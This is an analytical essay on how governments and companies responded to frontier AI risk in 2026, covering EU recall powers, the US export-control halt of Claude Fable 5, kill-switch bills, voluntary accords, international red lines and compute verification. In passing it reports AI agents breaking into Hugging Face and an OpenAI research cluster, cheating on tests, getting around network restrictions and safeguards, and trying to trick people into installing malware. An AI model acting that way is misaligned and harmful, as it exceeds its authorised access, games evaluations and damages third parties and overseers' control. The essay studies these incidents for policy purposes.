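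Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall models. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

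A recall would protect European customers, but it wouldn't stop a company from training the model in California or running it internally, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's evaluation unit also has just 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests are a sensible first step if the Commission wants a later recall to survive in court, but they are much too slow for an emergency like the July attack, which was over in days.

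### Did the US government halt Claude Fable 5?

The United States has no law for stopping a dangerous AI model, but its government stopped one in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed for a smaller group of users.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no good way to tell American users from foreign ones at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

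On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. So a government did halt a deployment, though formally it only restricted exports.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis was shaky, for reasons that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out:

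- Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Its order covered foreigners from everywhere and named no such use.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, but only if the company *releases* the technology. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's files or code.
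- In 2016 the same part of Commerce explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

The best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But software buyers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release. Lawfare's analysis was more favorable to the government, finding a "facially plausible" legal framework, but it was published before the letter became public, so the Harvard analysis is better informed. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce gave way.

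It is even harder to judge whether the halt was justified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without such a workaround. Anthropic had an interest in playing this down, but Commerce published no evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress only that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said that no such review was required.

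Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no company can make its safeguards impossible to get around. Under the *Science* proposal, Anthropic would have had to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, and a regulator would have published the definition of "acceptable" in advance. In June nobody had set a limit on acceptable risk, so the two sides had nothing to judge the flaw by. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell what had become safer by 30 June.

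The episode shows that halting a closed model is practical, because a company can switch it off for hundreds of millions of users within hours. No government could do the same to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### A licence in all but name

A June executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler, who runs the export controls, was asked how officials would make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which makes the scheme not very voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as a licensing body would.

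OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported.

For a few weeks in 2026, Washington came close to the licensing that Bengio and colleagues wanted, but only for two companies and without published criteria or a statute. This is probably the worst way to do it. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it learns about in a private letter, and an administration could use the same method against a company it dislikes. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

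### Three proposals for a kill switch

Several groups have since tried to write such a power into law. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill (summarised in Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). In November, a California agency report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended an emergency shutdown power (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

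| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | After an incident outside structured testing |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | When there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
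| California's recommendations | State officials, at once, with a court reviewing the order afterwards | When there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |

Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill wouldn't cover that attack. It excludes incidents that happen in tests, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, while the main model in the July attack was unreleased. The bill therefore wouldn't allow an emergency order in such a case, and its fines of up to $20 million a day for defying one wouldn't apply.

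Anthropic's draft, by contrast, could apply to an escaped model, but officials would have to persuade a judge that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, could soon follow. That would have been hard in July, while the agents were still looking for clues about a test score. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want this, because it lost its best product for 18 days as a result of a letter, but the restriction would slow down justified halts as well as unjustified ones.

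California's version would work best in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately, the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and officials would have to use the mildest measure that removes the danger and lift it once the danger passes. Still, a court might take weeks to correct a mistake, leaving customers without the model. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who pulls them, what they shut off and when that is justified. That is a fair criticism of most of the proposals, though California's experts at least specified who would pull the switch and when it would be justified.

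The same experts also want a safety regime close to the one in the *Science* paper. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed auditors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials might assign the auditors so that companies don't choose their own. The state could also cap the use of AI to design new AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

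None of this is binding yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The federal proposals had also "yet to become law" in late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### Liability, security and automatic triggers

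New legislation isn't needed to establish liability where courts can apply existing law. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The case should test the standard of foreseeable harm that Bengio and colleagues proposed. Before July, a company might have argued that nobody could foresee its agents attacking strangers, but that argument will be much weaker the next time it happens.

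The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House task force is considering how liability laws apply to AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

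Signatories to the EU's code agree to defend their models against insiders, non-state attackers and any other attackers they expect. The American state laws let each company describe its own protections. Neither the code nor these laws require a company to prove that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI would have struggled to prove this in July, because its own AI agents broke into one of its research clusters that month.

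Automatic triggers exist only in a crude form. A developer that crosses the EU's computing threshold takes on stricter duties without a new vote, but there is only one threshold. Developers of two models trained with the same computing power have the same duties, even if only one of the models can break into a power grid. The duties also don't relax when progress slows. Thresholds based on what a model can do appear only in the companies' own safety frameworks.

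### What happened to the companies' promises?

Bengio and colleagues intended if-then commitments to fill the gap until laws were ready. The day after their paper came out, 16 companies made such promises at the AI Seoul Summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

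Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy honestly describes how a company in a race behaves, but the change removes most of the promise's value. It lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close, which is when the danger of cutting corners is greatest.

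Companies did pause some work that summer. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of one type until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training environments. After another agent got around network restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

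The August pause at OpenAI partly supports if-then commitments, because the company's next model was then nearing the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. The other pauses followed incidents that had already happened. In every case the company itself decided which work to stop and when the danger had passed. The pauses cost real money and were probably sincere, but outsiders had no way to object if a company restarted too early.

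The federal government's main answer to that summer's incidents was another promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts:

1. controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't;
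2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor that checks them independently;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that reads the audits and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The first layer directly addresses what happened in July. The accord also covers training, which the EU's recall power doesn't. But each company hires its own auditor, nobody has defined what a model must pass, and only the company's own directors can enforce anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face an FTC case for deceiving the public, though the penalty would be for the broken promise, not for the unsafe model.

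At a meeting on 3 December, the companies at least accepted deadlines, agreeing to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired the auditors, but they will learn much less about what the auditors find unless the companies publish it.

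### Where is the third of the budget?

The request for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety has had the least success. Neither the laws nor the accord set a minimum. Companies don't have to disclose what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't tell how far they are from a third. The *Science* paper's figure of 1–3% counts publications, and a company could spend heavily on safety without publishing much.

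The best-known promise of this type came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The promise was public and specific, and the company was growing fast, but it still seems to have failed within a year.

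A disclosure rule would be a more realistic first step than a quota. California's experts recommended that developers report how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Developers could report how much they use for safety research on the same form. Companies would stretch the definition of safety, but a regulator could compare them and see whether the share used for safety research was rising or falling.

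### Why did governments stop short?

Cost explains much of the pattern. Reporting to a regulator takes some staff time, while a halt can take away a company's main product, so developers have much more reason to lobby against measures that restrict them. To address opponents' concerns about California's SB 53, for example, legislators dropped a requirement to hire independent auditors starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a key definition by regulation.

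Competition makes each company reluctant to stop alone, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. Competition is a weaker reason for governments not to act, because a law that binds every developer removes the problem within its territory. But Bores and colleagues, the legislators behind the three state laws, evidently doubted that legislation could come fast enough, since they turned to the laboratories in September.

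Rivalry with China is the usual argument against restrictions in Washington, but it only partly fits the record. The task force's official purpose includes making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and a halt on American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Yet the one time the US government stopped a frontier model, it was to keep foreigners from using it, under powers that Congress had created for foreign threats. A government that feared China above all would also want American models to be secure against Chinese hackers, and no federal law requires that either. Rivalry can't easily explain this omission, because stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. More likely, good enough security is very expensive and nobody is sure how to achieve it.

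The federal government's position matters more. President Trump has repeatedly rejected broad legislation and prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warns that companies may use safety fears to get rules that keep competitors out. He has a point about licences, which can shut out newcomers. But most leading developers are American, so a federal refusal leaves the strongest measures to states, whose laws Congress may still override.

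Doubts about the evidence were a respectable reason for caution about stronger measures in 2024, when no AI agent had attacked a company on its own. That reason became much weaker in July 2026, and most of the proposals for shutdown powers appeared after that. The public isn't holding politicians back either. In a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults wanted to pause AI development.

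Another doubt is whether officials could use these powers well. Officials who require a safety case, grant a licence or order a halt have to decide whether a particular model is safe enough, while those who only collect reports don't. The dispute over Fable 5 shows how badly such a decision can go without agreed tests. A lack of expertise isn't the whole explanation, though, since Britain has one of the best testing institutes but no law at all. The EU adopted the strongest powers and has far fewer frontier companies of its own to lose, which suggests that economic interest matters at least as much.

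It may also simply be too early to judge. Five months is a short time in which to write, negotiate and pass a law.

### Did the scientists' statements change anything?

Some people who wrote the statements later helped write rules. Bengio chaired the group of independent experts that drafted the part of the EU's code on technical ways to reduce risk. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the *Science* paper and took part in the Venice dialogue, was one of four outside experts who advised on California's November recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Those recommendations look a lot like the *Science* paper, with outside testing from the start of training and a power to halt.

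These documented links between people and rules show that some signers had access to governments, but not that they gained it by signing the texts. A government looking for an expert on AI and law could have found Hadfield through her research alone.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of IDAIS, made the strongest claim of direct influence. He said in 2024 that many governments, "including China", had used its statements as a reference when writing their policies and regulations, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a press release from the organisation that hosted the meeting. Zhang is well placed to know, but he also had a reason to praise his own project, and he named no policy. China's voluntary safety framework does discuss loss of control, which fits his claim. Its binding rules mostly cover what chatbots tell users, which the dialogues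 didn't ask for.

The *Science* paper was published on 20 May 2024, too late to shape the EU AI Act or the commitments companies made in Seoul. EU governments gave the Act their final approval the next day, the same day the companies announced their commitments. But negotiators had settled the Act's content months earlier, and the companies can't have drafted their commitments overnight. The October 2023 draft of the paper came out early enough to have reached both groups, but that only makes influence possible.

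SB 53 has a different kind of documented source, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the legislature's findings refer to (*California SB 53*, 2025). The report argued neither for nor against any particular bill, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". That phrase fairly describes SB 53, which requires companies to publish their plans but doesn't let anyone veto them.

The incidents of 2026 seem to have mattered more for the stronger measures than any signed statement. Bores and colleagues pointed to agents that cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and they named no scientists' statement. Their call to "pace the frontier" echoes "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of five weeks earlier. They may have taken the phrase from the letter, but that wouldn't show that they took the idea from it too.

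In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Bengio and Hinton publicly supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm about rogue agents, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The scientists had been asking for much the same thing throughout. The biggest change since the veto was that AI agents had broken into real companies. Politics had changed too, since Newsom is widely expected to run for president and now presents the policy as a contrast with Trump's. He could also turn for a plan to someone who had helped write one two years earlier.

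## What have states agreed with one another?

A California law wouldn't reach a developer in Hangzhou, so in the *Science* paper and the dialogue statements the scientists also asked for measures that no government can take alone: agreed red lines, a body linking national safety authorities, joint plans for incidents and emergencies, market access that depends on meeting common standards, and ways to verify that others comply. By early December 2026, states had signed many declarations but had adopted none of these measures in binding form.

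The main binding treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. They may exempt national security, and the treaty does not limit the capabilities of AI systems. The texts and bodies in the table create no binding duties for states.

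| Text or body | Who took part | Notable absences | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None among the main AI powers | The International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | A plan to set thresholds for severe risks |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | China | Joint tests and shared methods |
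| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | US, Britain | General principles |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | Open to all UN members | The US voted against the panel's membership | A first thematic brief; talks in Geneva |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Over 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | None among the main AI powers | Voluntary cooperation |
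| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Three requests |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | Everyone else | One confirmed round of talks; an incident channel agreed in principle |

### Thresholds that ministers never set

At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a statement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the danger together but did not agree to any limits.

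Ministers went further at the AI Seoul Summit six months later. Their statement described capabilities that would pose severe risks, such as helping non-state groups obtain biological or chemical weapons, or evading human oversight by deceiving people. It also covered AI systems that replicate without explicit human approval, in wording very close to the red line scientists had signed in Beijing ten weeks earlier. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and wanted proposals by the next summit, in Paris. China's delegation attended but didn't sign.

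The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds and dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and neglected national security. A year later in New Delhi, the organisers got both countries to sign by asking for less. That declaration was voluntary and largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

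### A network without China

The Venice signers wanted a link between national authorities. The closest body to this is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members founded in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their own names that year.

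The new name describes the work fairly well. Members run the same tests on the same model and try to find out why their results differ. This is useful groundwork for any treaty. Scores can differ because one team gave the model more time. British and Japanese testers can resolve that on a call, but American and Chinese testers might accuse each other of cheating.

The network is nearly useless as an emergency body, though, because it can't order anyone to act and has no Chinese member to warn. Singapore's proposed incident-reporting pilot might fill some of the gap.

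### What can the United Nations do?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts review the evidence every year but are not allowed to prescribe policy. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

By September the panel had issued its first thematic brief. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it and urged experts from the frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The panel could give poorer countries advice that doesn't come from Washington, Beijing or a company. But it overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report, and its mandate excludes military AI.

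The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The General Assembly set it up for governments to exchange views. It ends with a summary by the chairs instead of a negotiated text, so it was never likely to produce red lines.

### The deadline of December 2026

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its signers urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" operating by then.

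The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with more than 200 prominent signers and 70 organisations, according to the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Its website now lists over 300 individuals and 90 organisations. All seven scientists who recur throughout the joint statements signed. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, which none of the leading American developers did.

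The organisers offer examples but do not ask signers to endorse any particular line. Most of the examples on *uses* of AI go well beyond extreme risks:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches;
- killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- passing off an AI system as a human;
- producing sexual abuse material or manipulating children;
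- manipulating large populations with persuasion better than any human expert's.

One of the examples on AI *behaviour* is the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is narrower than the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, because a developer could still build such an agent and keep it under control.

States have made the most progress on nuclear launches. The call's organisers say that all 193 UNESCO members have adopted the ban on mass surveillance. This is true but misleading, because UNESCO's 2021 text is a recommendation that no one can enforce. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for over a decade before the call without agreeing on a treaty.

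With less than a month left, there is no sign that governments are negotiating a general agreement on red lines, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. Fifteen months was not unreasonably short, since Canada challenged other countries to agree on a landmine treaty in October 1996 and the treaty was signed in December 1997. But Canada and its partners managed this by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. An AI treaty without those countries would leave out nearly every frontier developer.

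The precedents the organisers cite, past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning, are also weaker than they sound. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. UN members failed to agree on a cloning treaty and settled for a declaration in 2005. A European protocol bans human cloning, but only in the countries that ratified it.

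### Twenty-two leaders and a possible institution

A year after the Global Call, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a similar statement, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on 21 September 2026. The 22 signers at launch included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems.

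The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that leaders had urged "binding safety measures". The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is weaker. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signers did not ask governments to do so. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.

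Their third and most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This is quite close to what the Venice signers proposed in 2024, although agreeing to explore an idea is a small commitment. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds. The testing institutes are the obvious candidates to measure whether a model has crossed one. Britain has such an institute, UK AISI, but the British prime minister did not sign the call.

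The leaders did not take up the Beijing idea of excluding countries from global markets if their rules fail an international audit. The European Union comes closest. It can act alone to bar a foreign company's model from its market for breaking EU law, but it judges the company and the model, not their home country's regulations. If the EU persuaded a few large economies to apply the same standard, companies would have a strong reason to meet it. This might be more realistic than a global audit, since it doesn't need US or Chinese consent.

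### Did the US and China meet again in November?

A large American delegation travelled to Switzerland in 2024 for a first attempt at talks with China about runaway AI. The Chinese side dismissed the subject as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to four attendees quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

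The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. The two countries held a first AI dialogue in September during their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China said "in" November, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

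It isn't clear whether that exchange happened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that it would cover sharing test methods and a direct way to send alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no other outlet seems to have reported it. By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the talks had taken place. They may have met quietly, though about a week of silence is odd for a meeting that both governments had advertised.

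After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. But it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. The article also asks whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, an army could still let software choose every target.

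### What an incident channel would need

The channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Suppose AI agents break into a Chinese hospital network during an American company's test. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and may well conclude that the US government is behind it. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation.

But officials can only pass on incidents they know about. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal rule requiring this, and California's law may not cover an attack like the one in July.

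The governments would also have to agree on what counts as serious. Triolo expects the trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. The July attack would probably have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. As of 17 November, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

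A harder problem is that the other side might not believe the call. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could also call and blame a rogue agent. To tell the difference, Chinese officials would want to see the agents' records, which an American company would be reluctant to hand over. Even a hotline therefore faces the problem of verification, which has held back every more ambitious proposal.

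### What would one state have to check?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without declaring it, and that every declared model must pass agreed tests. Each government would need to check the other's claims about where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for, and how the models performed on the tests.

Chips are the easiest part to check. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start from production and sales records. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and show up clearly in satellite images. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a trusted server within 10 milliseconds of the request must be within about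 1,000 kilometres of it. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because it might be far away or on a bad connection.

Even a small hidden stock of chips is enough to matter. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and manage 40% of that in practice, would together reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. They would need perhaps 15 megawatts, which a government could supply to an ordinary industrial estate without attracting attention. If training algorithms keep becoming 2.5 times more efficient every year, as the *Science* paper estimated, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 116 days a year later.

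Checking what declared chips are doing is harder, but the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a plausible method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would then choose some chips at random, read their fingerprints, and rerun short stretches of the recorded training to check that the resulting model matches the fingerprints.

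Checking a random sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. If the run uses 1% of a country's declared chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that it uses (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). This calculation assumes that each chip's saved fingerprints would reveal the run. It also covers only declared chips, so these checks can't detect a run on chips the inspectors don't know about.

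Test results are the hardest to trust. A digital fingerprint can show that the tested model is the one on the market, but not that the testers were thorough enough or that the model performed as well as it could. Friendly governments already run joint tests, but rivals would be warier of sharing their testing methods.

| What to check | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, satellite images, response times | Usable now for large sites; weak against small or smuggled stocks |
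| What the chips are doing | Power and network monitoring, fingerprints, reruns of training | Mostly research proposals and prototypes |
| How a model performed | Joint or double-blind testing | In use between friendly institutes |
| Whether anyone is hiding something | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Long established, but unreliable |

Better technology won't remove the conflict of interest. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals enough to make the complying side less secure. Inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is training may also learn how to copy the model or sabotage the building. Governments have not created the funds the Venice signers proposed for developing less revealing monitoring methods, although some national programmes support related work.

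### Is the Cold War a good precedent?

The Beijing signers pointed out that scientists and governments had cooperated in the depths of the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. The comparison is encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other even less than the United States and China do now. They also found ways to verify limits without on-site inspections. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Soviet leaders did not accept regular on-site inspections of missile sites until 1987.

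A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also do ordinary work, such as serving banks, whereas a missile silo has only one use. Governments have faced this problem before with uranium, because the same kind of plant can enrich it for power stations or for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles this by tracking the scarce material. Inspectors can similarly count advanced chips, which are the closest thing AI has to uranium.

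I find that reply only partly convincing on the objection's own terms, but a worse problem lies in the amounts.

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has stood for decades. If the amount had shrunk as fast as the computing power needed for a given AI model, a bomb would need about a quarter of a kilogram after five years, which is too little for inspectors to track.

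Defenders of the comparison can answer that new dangers appear first in the largest training runs, which are the easiest to find. Inspections would then give governments time to repair software and prepare hospitals while only a few known developers have a dangerous capability. That delay would be worth having, but it would not be a lasting limit. The 1972 agreement had a similar weakness, since both sides put more warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

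In one respect, AI should be easier to control than missiles. A country that cheated on a missile treaty gained an advantage over its rival, but a country that secretly builds a system it can't control also endangers itself. Governments might therefore keep a red line on loss of control even with weak inspections, but only if they believe in the danger, and the Chinese delegation in 2024 evidently didn't. Mythos has since alarmed both governments, but the Los Angeles Times describes them as worried mainly about a cyberweapon that could get into banks and government databases, and fear of such a weapon gives a government a reason to want one.
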